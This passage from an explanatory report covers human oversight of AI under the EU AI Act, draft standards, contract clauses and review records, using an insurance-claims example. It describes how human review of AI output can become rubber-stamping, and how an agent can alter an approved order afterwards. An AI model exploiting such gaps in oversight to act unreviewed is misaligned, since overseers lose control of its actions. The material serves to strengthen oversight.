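The chatbot's maker would then no longer count as the provider of that system, but it would have to help the handler. Since July 2026 the Act has specified that this help includes, where relevant, technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The handler needs this information to tell its reviewers which errors to look for.

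However, the chatbot's maker owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A single sentence in its documentation could be enough. Another paragraph of Article 25 requires a written agreement on information and technical access between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies an AI model or component for it. That paragraph exempts suppliers of some free and open-source tools, but not suppliers that have ruled out high-risk use. The article does not specify how the two paragraphs apply together, so the handler should ask for the information before it builds anything.

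### When the duties apply

None of these duties applies yet. The EU had planned to apply most of them from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation became law in July 2026, while the proposed changes to Article 22 of the GDPR were still under negotiation.

Articles 14, 25 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists in Annex III, such as credit scoring. For AI in products that already fall under certain EU safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028. The two-person rule for biometric matches is part of Article 14, so it also applies from December 2027.

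The Act will not cover many older systems. A high-risk system on the market before the relevant date will be covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. One lawfully sold copy is enough to exempt later copies of the same type and model. An insurer could therefore buy an unchanged 2027 claims system in 2029 and have no duties under Article 26, while a competitor using a newer product would have them. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

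### Two operators of one system

The Act's definition of a deployer, which the law firm Taylor Wessing quotes in *Obligations on deployers*, covers an organisation "using an AI system under its authority". The handler clearly fits, and the insurer probably does too if its employees log in to the same system to approve payments. If the insurer only receives a file of finished proposals, it may not be a deployer, although it loses ten times as much from an error. In that case, its employees could not rely on Article 14 for a usable screen.

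The think tank CERRE observes in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) that real AI supply chains are often far more complex than the roles in the Act. Article 26 places duties on each deployer but has no provision for two deployers that share a system. If the handler and the insurer are both deployers, they have to settle the details themselves.

| Subject | Duty of each operator | What the two companies must agree |
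|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Assign competent people with training, authority and support | Whether one company's reviewers can act for both |
| Supplier's instructions | Follow them | Whether a required approval has to happen once or twice |
| Input data | Ensure that the data it controls are relevant and representative | Who checks a file to which both contribute |
| Signs of danger | Suspend use and inform the supplier or distributor and the authority | Whether to warn each other, and what happens to open claims |
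| Affected people | Tell them that a high-risk system is involved in the decision | Which company contacts the claimant |

Neither operator has a duty to warn the other, which could cause harm. If the handler discovers that the AI misreads medical reports and wrongly refuses injured claimants, the handler must stop using the system and notify the software company and the authority. But Article 26 does not require it to tell the insurer, whose staff may go on confirming refusals until the software company contacts them.

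The two operators may also monitor the system under different rules. A financial institution fulfils the Act's general monitoring duty by complying with EU financial law on internal governance. If only the insurer qualifies, it can use its existing procedures, while the handler has to follow the software company's instructions.

Article 26 has no rule on whose level of review prevails. The handler might check a sample of proposals and the insurer might want a person to approve every one, and both could be following the law. The supplier's instructions are the only oversight measures that bind both companies, so they could ask the supplier to include the stricter level in its instructions. The supplier may refuse, because its other customers would have to follow the same instructions.

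The Commission must issue guidelines on applying these articles, which include Article 26 since the July amendment. The guidelines could explain how joint operators should share the duties.

### The draft European standard

Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act leave most practical details to technical standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the work of the joint committee drafting them. The committee's draft on human oversight is prEN 18229-3. The German standards institute DIN published an English version on 7 August 2026 and accepted comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

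DIN sells the draft but provides the table of contents free of charge. DIN's table of contents lists three categories of oversight measure:

- retrospective review
- intervention triggered by an alert
- continuous monitoring.

These names resemble review after the fact, the escalation triggers that some AI agents use, and review during operation. None of the three refers to approval before an output takes effect, though a heading on remote biometric identification mentions the technical prevention of "unreviewed identification outputs". The headings identify only subjects, so they do not show whether the draft would ever require approval of an insurance claim.

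Another part covers measures the operator carries out. Its headings refer to conditions and documentation, limits on residual risk (the risk that remains after other measures), and notifications. These subjects are directly relevant to how much work the software company may leave to the handler.

The draft's only heading on the independence of reviewers is in the part on remote biometric identification, where the Act requires two separate verifications. Partners that want two independent checks on a loan or a claim should therefore write their own definition of independence.

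The standard is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. An operator can still use the standard to compare products or learn what to ask a supplier.

CEN and CENELEC want the AI Act standards to be available by the end of 2026. In October 2025 they decided to skip the usual final vote on a standard if the enquiry into the draft goes well. They would then address the comments in the next version, so a company that objected to a clause this autumn might have to wait until that version for any change.

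### Guidance and legal presumption

Once published, the standard will gain its special legal effect only after the Commission checks that it matches the AI Act and lists it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities will then presume that a system built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, and it will be up to them to prove otherwise, as the European Commission explains.

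This presumption concerns the system, so it may protect the software company if somebody questions the stop button, but it does not show that the handler has given its reviewers enough time to use the button.

A separate international draft, ISO/IEC 42105, is titled *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems*. DIN's listing of it (2025) gives 16 February 2026 as the end of the German enquiry. Companies in any country could use such guidance as a common reference, but following it would not create a presumption under EU law. European bodies can adopt international standards, which could then go through the Commission's review, but these standards may not fit the Act. For example, the Commission asked for a new quality management standard because the existing one, ISO/IEC 42001, has different goals and definitions.

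### Singapore's approach

The AI Act assigns duties by legal role, while Singapore's official guidance on AI agents starts from what the agent may do without a person's approval. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities rather than a law, deals more directly with systems that several organisations run together. It would make whoever runs the coordinating software responsible for oversight along the whole chain.

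If the handler's software passed each claim from assessment to payment, this recommendation would make the handler responsible for ensuring that somebody reviews the claim. That would fill the gap that Article 26 leaves between two operators, but it would give the responsibility to the company that loses only 100 euros from an error and has no authority over the insurer's staff. The Act's division is more complicated, but it at least keeps each company answerable for its own reviewers.

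### Why compliance is hard to test

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two methods. An auditor can use a checklist to check, for example, whether the overseers have received training, know about automation bias and have a stop button. Or researchers can observe overseers at work and measure how often they detect and correct bad outputs.

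A checklist is easy to use, but weak oversight can pass it. Suppose two teams of claims reviewers have the same training certificates and controls, so their checklists are identical. Each team receives claims containing 200 errors a month. One team catches 80% of them and misses 40, while the other is tired, catches 50% and misses 100. A longer checklist helps only to a degree, because an auditor could always ask about more skills and working conditions.

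Measuring performance avoids this problem, but it takes time and people who know how to run experiments. The results may not hold for another use of the system, and it is unclear how often to repeat the tests after software updates or staff changes. Some duties are also hard to measure. A tester would need to determine whether an overseer "remains aware" of automation bias, or choose which of several incompatible definitions of fairness to apply.

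Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any form of oversight could count as compliant, since an organisation can always justify its choice afterwards. Small businesses might instead avoid AI because they cannot tell what the law requires.

Cost is less of a problem when testing reviewers of routine work such as insurance claims. Having reviewers read 100 planted errors costs about 500 euros, although preparing realistic ones costs more. Many claims also have a known right answer, because the policy either covers floods or does not. It is much harder to test whether someone would stop a machine in an emergency that happens once in ten years.

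Langer and colleagues suggest one solution, which is to start with a checklist and add experiments if the result is unclear. This suits a regulator with many companies to inspect. But two companies that rely on each other's reviewers should measure performance from the start, because the insurer needs to know how many errors will reach it.

### Whether common standards would align partners

The case for common standards is that partners would have similar controls, describe them in the same words and have less to negotiate. In *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), the German engineering association VDE says it expects the European standard to offer structured methods for turning the legal duties into engineering and governance measures. The EU also hopes that timely standards and guidance will stop its member states from applying the Act differently.

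This would align the partners' tools more than their levels of review. The handler and the insurer could use the same certified system with the same reject button, but the insurer would still want review at many error rates where the handler would not. A standard could remove the disagreement by fixing one level of review for both, but a level that suits injury claims would waste reviewers' time on claims for broken windows. Langer and colleagues likewise expect the right amount of oversight, and the skills it requires, to depend on the context.

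Even so, a common minimum would be useful because some functions are easy to check and a review is worthless without them. For example, a reviewer who cannot reject a proposal has a catch rate of zero. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) turns the Act's requirements into such checks. Testers confirm that a person can take control at any time, assess whether people can supervise the system and intervene, and look for documented oversight arrangements in the organisation. These checks would reveal a system that gives the insurer's employee only a "pay" button, and the partners could run them before spending money on planted errors.

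Shared terms would help too. Article 14 mentions disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and the draft standard has a separate heading for each. In the claims example, an employee might ignore a proposal, replace it with a different decision, or undo it after the insurer has paid. If the handler promises that the insurer can "reverse" any decision, the insurer should check whether that includes getting the money back. The companies could take these definitions from the standard and negotiate only what it does not set, such as which claims a person reads, how long they spend reading, and how many errors they must catch.

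## Contract terms and records that show a review took place

The handler and the insurer could use their contract to settle the details of human review that no standard sets for them. Many contracts contain only a sentence such as "AI generated outputs shall be subject to human review." According to an article on Mondaq, a website that carries law firms' commentary, this promise also appears in company policies and suppliers' answers to customers, and it may be completely accurate. The handler could keep the promise by having one employee glance down a list of last week's payments. The sentence doesn't specify which proposals a person reviews, whether they do so before payment, what they see, how much time they have, or whether they can reject a proposal without getting into trouble.

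AI suppliers often leave their users in the same position. Mitchell and colleagues observe that guidelines and on-screen messages tell people to "double-check" an AI's output, but the products offer almost nothing to help them do it.

### Promise, procedure and evidence

The Mondaq article points out that companies use the word "control" for a promise, the procedure that carries it out, and the evidence that somebody followed the procedure. In the claims example, the promise might be that a person approves every refusal. Under the procedure, the software would hold each refusal until a trained employee had read the file and decided. The evidence would be an entry for each claim showing who decided, when, and what they looked at.

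A contract term requiring review, the review itself and a record of it can each exist without the others. A contract may require approval while the software approves everything automatically after 24 hours. The handler's staff may review outputs carefully but keep no record, so the insurer cannot tell that they did. Or the software may record an approval for every output even though the people approving them read none of them.

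The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wrote in September 2026 that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement. Crick (2026) adds in *Human rights in the loop* that organisations should have evidence for their claims about oversight.

### The EU's model clauses

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are a template that public bodies can attach to a contract when they buy an AI system. They are a working document and not the Commission's official position. The Public Buyers Community's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* provides a commentary and a lighter version for systems that are not high-risk.

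Suppose the handler bought its system from the software company under the clauses. The table compares the clauses with the terms that a usable agreement on review needs.

| Subject | EU model clauses | What the partners would still have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs covered | The parties describe the system and its purpose | Which proposals a person reads |
| Reviewers | The supplier makes it possible for people to understand, reject and stop the system's output | Who reviews, with what training, authority and caseload |
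| Time limits | None for reviews | How long a reviewer may take, and what happens if nobody is available |
| Disclosure of AI use | The supplier documents the system | Which parts of a claim file AI wrote |
| Model changes | A new assessment after a "Substantial Modification" | Notice of smaller updates |
| Audit and tests | The supplier tests the system, and the buyer may audit the supplier | Tests of the people who review |
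| Escalation | The supplier corrects faults and informs the buyer | Who decides when reviewers disagree |
| Liability | Indemnities for claims about intellectual property, data protection and similar rights | Who pays for a wrong decision that a reviewer missed |

The EU model clauses on human oversight largely repeat the AI Act's list of what a supplier must make possible. An optional clause refers to further measures in an annex, but the annex contains only a heading and a request to describe them. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, criticises the clauses for setting no substantive requirements of their own. A general template cannot specify how many claims a person should read, but it could at least have included fields for who reviews, when, and how much.

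The audit clause is more useful. The buyer may audit the supplier once a year and whenever there is a substantial modification, and may interview the supplier's staff and visit its premises. The buyer normally pays the auditor and the supplier's reasonable costs, but owes the supplier nothing if the audit finds that the supplier broke its obligations. However, the audit covers only the supplier's duties, so it could show that the software company's reject button works, but not whether the handler's staff ever use it.

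### Templates for AI services and automated contracts

Australia's government published its own model clauses on 17 March 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) model clauses* (2025), a note from AGS, the government's legal service. The clauses also cover suppliers that use AI while providing some other service. Such a supplier must tell the buyer and get "prior written approval" before using AI, as the French firm DDG explains, and it stays fully responsible for the work. For AI tools that a supplier helps an agency develop, JWS (2025) lists further duties, including effective human oversight and a "circuit breaker" that stops the system at once.

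The clauses were published three months after the employment department hired Deloitte. If the contract had contained the approval clause, Deloitte would have needed permission to use AI on the footnotes as well as on the computer code. The department would then have known about the risk, but somebody would still have had to look up the cited books.

The European Law Institute and UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, have drafted terms for companies whose software makes or carries out contracts without a person, in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026). The institute has not yet approved them. Under one term, neither company may challenge the validity of an action "solely" because no human supervised it. This stops a company from getting out of a bad deal on the grounds that its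 own software agreed to it.

If the claims companies applied that term to the proposals they exchange, the insurer could not treat a proposal as invalid merely because nobody at the handler had read it. The companies would therefore need a separate contractual duty to review, with a remedy for breaching it.

The draft also requires each company to set up its software to follow the limits in the contract, which could include "no refusal without a person's approval". But it allows the parties to exclude "unexpected outcomes" from a company's responsibility, and one of its definitions of that term covers any action outside the contract's limits. If the handler's software sent a refusal that nobody had approved, the handler might use this exclusion to deny responsibility for it. The companies should state that a missed review never counts as an unexpected outcome.

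### A review schedule for the claims example

An article on Mondaq about installing AI agents recommends that a contract start from the business process and specify which decisions an agent may make and where a person must still review them. Suppose the claims companies have chosen to let the handler review the riskiest fifth of proposals for both of them, and that this fifth includes every refusal. They could attach this schedule to their contract:

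1. A trained employee of the handler reviews every refusal and every high-risk payment before it takes effect. The insurer makes other payments without review.
2. The reviewer has the claim form, policy, photographs and repair bill, and records a view before opening the AI's proposal. The reviewer can approve, change or reject the proposal without asking a manager. Nobody reviews more than 60 proposals a day.
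3. The reviewer decides within two working days. If no reviewer is available, the proposal waits. The exception is a proposed payment of up to 1,000 euros for urgent repairs, which the insurer makes at once and the handler reviews on the next working day.
4. The handler marks every document in the file that AI wrote or summarised, and sends a review record with each proposal it has reviewed.
5. The handler gives 14 days' notice of any change to the AI model. After the change, people review all proposals until a careful audit of 400 low-risk payments finds no more than four errors.
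6. Each month the insurer audits 400 low-risk payments and plants 50 wrong proposals among the high-risk ones. If the handler's reviewers catch fewer than 105 of the 150 planted in a quarter, the insurer takes over their work at the handler's expense until they pass a new test.
7. Either company may hold a payment it doubts. A named manager from each company reviews it within one working day. If the managers disagree, the insurer decides.
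8. The handler compensates the insurer for losses on any proposal that it should have reviewed and did not. The insurer bears the loss from errors that a proper review missed.

The pass mark in the sixth term separates good teams from weak ones fairly well. A team that catches 80% of errors would almost never fail, while one that catches 60% would pass about once in a hundred quarters.

The eighth term makes the handler pay only for mistakes in cases where the review was skipped. The high-risk fifth contains 160 errors a month, and careful reviewers still miss 32 of them. If the handler had to pay 1,000 euros for each missed error, it would owe 32,000 euros a month for work that costs it 10,000, and it would probably refuse the job or raise its price. Under the schedule, skipping a review saves the handler 5 euros but costs it an average of 80 in compensation, provided the insurer can show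 that nobody did the review.

If a supplier refuses to indemnify its customer for inaccurate outputs, the customer can ask instead for a duty to keep a human in the loop, according to National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026). The article also recommends that suppliers label work they produce with AI and that liability limits reflect foreseeable harm.

### An urgent claim

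Suppose a storm tears the tiles off a family's roof on a Saturday evening, and they ask their insurer for 900 euros to have the roof temporarily covered. If the AI proposes to pay, the third term lets the insurer send the money at once. Even if 8% of such proposals were wrong, as in the rest of the high-risk group, errors would cost the insurer at most 72 euros per unreviewed payment on average.

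If the AI proposes a refusal, however, the family must wait for a decision until a reviewer returns on Monday. The approval requirement prevents a wrong refusal, but rain can still get in during the wait. The schedule therefore needs an on-call reviewer with authority to pay, and a second person to call if the first does not answer.

### A model update

If the software company replaces the model without telling the handler, the handler cannot give notice of the change. The fifth term therefore works only if the handler's contract with the software company requires the company to notify the handler of such changes.

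Solicitors Journal's *Why Agentic AI makes human judgment more important* warns that suppliers often reserve a broad right to update their products, which they may use to keep logs for a shorter time, record fewer actions, or move audit functions to a more expensive subscription. An administrator who switches on a new feature may also accept online terms that override the negotiated ones. The article suggests requiring notice of significant changes, a commitment not to weaken the logs, and a right to leave if the supplier removes a critical function. The EU model clauses would not cover every such update, because a change counts as a substantial modification only if it affects compliance or the system's intended purpose.

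Once the handler knows about the update, the audit costs only about 2,000 euros, which covers reading the 400 or so low-risk payments that the companies process in a working day. If 0.5% of these payments are still wrong, the audit will find more than four errors only about one time in twenty. If the share has risen to 2%, the audit will find four or fewer errors, and so miss the change, about one time in ten. An undetected rise of that size would let through another 120 errors a month, costing the two companies 132,000 euros.

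### A reviewer who approves everything

The handler needs two people for the high-risk proposals, and each sees about 80 genuine errors a month. Suppose one of them starts to approve everything, while the other still catches 80% of errors. The records will still show a name, a time and a decision for every claim. The team will catch only about 60 of the 150 planted errors and fail the test, but the insurer will not know this until the end of the quarter. By then, 192 more errors than usual will have got through, costing the companies 211,200 euros.

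The schedule should therefore also set a limit for individuals. For example, anyone who misses five planted errors in a row could stop reviewing until a manager has checked their recent work. A reviewer who approves everything would reach that limit in about four working days. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors would reach it by chance in fewer than 1% of months.

### What a review record should contain

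A simple record has a box for "reviewed", like the one that platforms can tick after viewing a file they report to NCMEC. The receiving partner can see that somebody looked at the output, but not what they checked. *Options for Verifying AI-Drafted Defense Acquisition Documents* (Andreas Ehstand, independent researcher, Divergent Options, 2026) gives an invented example. A supplier's contract allows delivery dates to move only with the buyer's written approval. An AI summary says that dates "may be adjusted", and a reviewer signs it. When the schedule slips months later, nobody can show whether the reviewer compared the summary with the contract.

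Ehstand proposes a record that separates what the reviewer did into distinct acts. It would identify the version they saw, the particular points they checked and the source they used for each, the decision they took and the alternatives they had, and who released the document under what authority. If the reviewer checked nothing, the record would say "observed only". In the claims example, it might look like this:

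| Part of the record | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Version seen | Proposal 4817, second version, from AI model 3.1 |
| Checked | Amount against the repair bill; storm cover against section 4 of the policy |
| Not checked | Whether the photographs show the insured house |
| Decision | Paid 3,700 euros instead of the proposed 4,200; could also have approved or refused |
| Released by | Claims reviewer 12, who may approve up to 10,000 euros |
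| Time | Opened at 10:02, decided at 10:09 |

The line for what nobody checked is an addition to Ehstand's list. It may be the most useful line for the insurer, whose staff could look at the photographs without checking the bill.

The terminology comes from an Internet-Draft on human oversight acts that Ehstand submitted in September 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The draft is one person's proposal and has no official standing. According to the notice in IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), Internet-Drafts are valid for at most six months, and people should cite them only as "work in progress". Companies can still use the categories in a contract, as long as they write out the definitions and do not refer to the draft as if it were a standard.

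If each record took a minute to write, the 2,000 high-risk reviews would take another 33 hours a month and cost about 1,670 euros more. This is affordable for proposals that are wrong 8% of the time, but would make less sense for routine payments.

### What the record cannot prove

As Ehstand acknowledges, a record alone does not establish that the checks happened or that they worked. The reviewer may have written "amount against the repair bill" without opening the bill, or may have opened it and misread it. The bill may also be a forgery that matches the proposal. A digital signature would show that nobody had changed the entry since the reviewer signed it, but not that the entry was true.

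Records also leave out much of what the reviewer knew. Futurium's *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* gives the example of a doctor who overrides a confident AI recommendation. Six months later, the hospital may be unable to show what the doctor saw on the screen, how confident the AI was, or which model version was running. The claims companies could partly solve this by saving a copy of the screen and the file when the reviewer makes a decision.

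### The draft European logging standard

Some of the evidence that a review took place can come from the logs that an AI system produces automatically. The draft European standard prEN 18229-1, a companion to the draft on human oversight, covers these logs. CEN opened it for comment in May 2026. Its catalogue entry gives a publication date of 30 May 2027, though CEN and CENELEC were aiming for the end of 2026.

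Under the draft, logs should help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help suppliers and operators monitor the system. It defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct how the system was functioning in enough detail for an authority or supplier to verify that it worked as intended. Its examples of events include changes in sensor readings, accuracy, security status and data quality. The table of contents mentions "Natural persons involved in review" only for remote biometric identification.

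A log that meets the standard could therefore be complete without showing who read an insurance claim. The handler and the insurer would have to ask the software company to record when a reviewer opens each document and enters a decision. They could then compare the log with the reviewer's own record. If the reviewer claims to have checked the policy but the log shows that nobody opened it, the reviewer's record is wrong. If the reviewer had it open for three minutes, the check probably took place, although the reviewer might not have been reading it.

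The companies also have to agree how long to keep the logs. Under the draft, if a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the supplier has to provide for keeping them until people can identify the harm and trace its cause. Under the EU model clauses, the supplier keeps the logs it controls until the contract ends, then hands them to the buyer. A claimant may dispute a refusal after the handler has changed its software supplier, so the insurer should make sure somebody still has the logs.

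### Agents that deal with another organisation's agents

The claims companies might also let software agents exchange the proposals and make the payments. The handler's agent would then report to the insurer's agent that a person had approved a claim, and the insurer's agent would have to determine whether to accept the report.

*Binding Named-Human Authorization Evidence into Agent-Action Records* (Schrock, 2026), another individual Internet-Draft, finds that many formats for recording what agents do have a place for a human's authorisation but don't define what an entry there means. An entry such as "approved" could mean that a person read the specific claim, clicked through a list of fifty, or gave the agent general permission last year.

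Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google introduced in 2025 for communication between agents, has an "input-required" status that lets an agent pause a task and ask the other side for more information. Either a person or another agent may supply the answer, and the receiving organisation cannot tell from the status which one did. If the insurer wants a person to answer, it needs a separate agreement and a way to verify the person's identity.

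The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced later that year, provides stronger evidence for purchases. In its first version, the user signs a document called a mandate, which covers either a specific basket of goods or future purchases within limits such as a maximum price. The seller can verify the signature and compare the purchase with the mandate. These checks show that someone with the user's signing key authorised the purchase, but not that they read what they signed. Both protocols may change, so partners should name the version they rely on in their contract.

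An approval can also go out of date. In *An AI agent’s biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky describes an employee who confirms a machinery order with a face scan. Two minutes later the agent finds a new spreadsheet and changes the quantity and the delivery address. The scan still proves who approved, but the order is no longer the one they saw. Tsipursky would tie the approval to the exact transaction on the screen, make it expire after a short time, and require a new decision if an important term changes.

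In the claims example, the reviewer might approve 3,700 euros before a corrected bill raises the amount to 4,300. If the approval includes a hash of the proposal, the insurer's agent can detect that the proposal has changed and send it back. Without the hash, the agent might pay the new amount based on the old approval.

iProov, a company that sells biometric identity checks, has published an experimental specification for this purpose. As Biometric Update's *iProov’s experimental HAPS protocol aims to close governance gaps for AI agents* explains, the software pauses a sensitive action, shows a person exactly what the agent wants to do, obtains proof that a real person is present and approves, and verifies this evidence before it continues. Organisations decide for themselves which actions need it and what counts as proof.

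The receiving organisation still has to trust the company that vouches for the person's presence. The insurer could verify that the approval came from the handler's system and matched the payment, but it would have to take the handler's word that the person was a trained reviewer, had the repair bill, and was not working through hundreds of requests that day. In *Agent Auditing Architecture*, Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) similarly ask whether the recorded actions of agents that work across organisations faithfully represent what the agents did. The insurer can partly check this by comparing the handler's records with its own bank statements, which show what it paid.

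### Whether records encourage box-ticking

Ehstand warns that reviewers may mark "checked" by default. If the handler judges its staff by their records, staff have a reason to complete the form quickly but no extra reason to read the file. The insurer may then check less because the records look thorough, which would leave the companies worse off than if they had no records.

A recorded approval can be poor evidence of careful review. *Approval is not oversight* (2026), an article by the software company Unless, reports that in a trial of Anthropic's programming agent with 1,053 paid testers, human review caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, while an automated check caught 89%. Every command that a tester wrongly approved would have a valid human approval in the log. Trained claims staff may perform differently, since the testers were reviewing a programming agent's commands. But if the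 handler's reviewers did as badly across all 10,000 proposals, each review would cost the two companies 5 euros and save them about 3.

Mondaq's *Governing AI That Acts, Part 2* dismisses memos that tell staff to "review carefully" as theatre and recommends random samples and adversarial audits. A sample can test whether the records are true. If a reviewer falsely records checking the bill for one claim in ten, a random sample of 30 records will contain at least one false record about 96% of the time. An auditor could compare the sample with the software's log to find the claims for which the reviewer never opened the bill.

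Unlike sampling, planted errors reveal a reviewer who opens every document but reads none of them, because the reviewer has to notice the error to pass. Tsipursky suggests a version that is hard to recognise, in which testers let an agent present a convincing request and then quietly change an important term. The insurer could copy a genuine claim and raise the repair bill from 1,300 to 3,100 euros in the AI's proposal, leaving the file unchanged.

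The insurer should choose the planted errors itself and keep them secret from the handler's managers, who have a reason to warn their staff. It should also count false alarms, and give more weight to the test results than to how neatly the reviewers fill in their records.

These methods suit large volumes better than small ones. If a handler sends only a hundred proposals a month, the insurer might plant ten a month without overloading the reviewers, and would need 15 months to reach 150. Ehstand's article describes a better alternative for small volumes. A second reviewer, who did not draft the document, compares only its most important terms with the source, for every high-value contract and a sample of the others. The insurer could do this itself by reading the policy and repair bill for the small handler's largest claims and all of its refusals.
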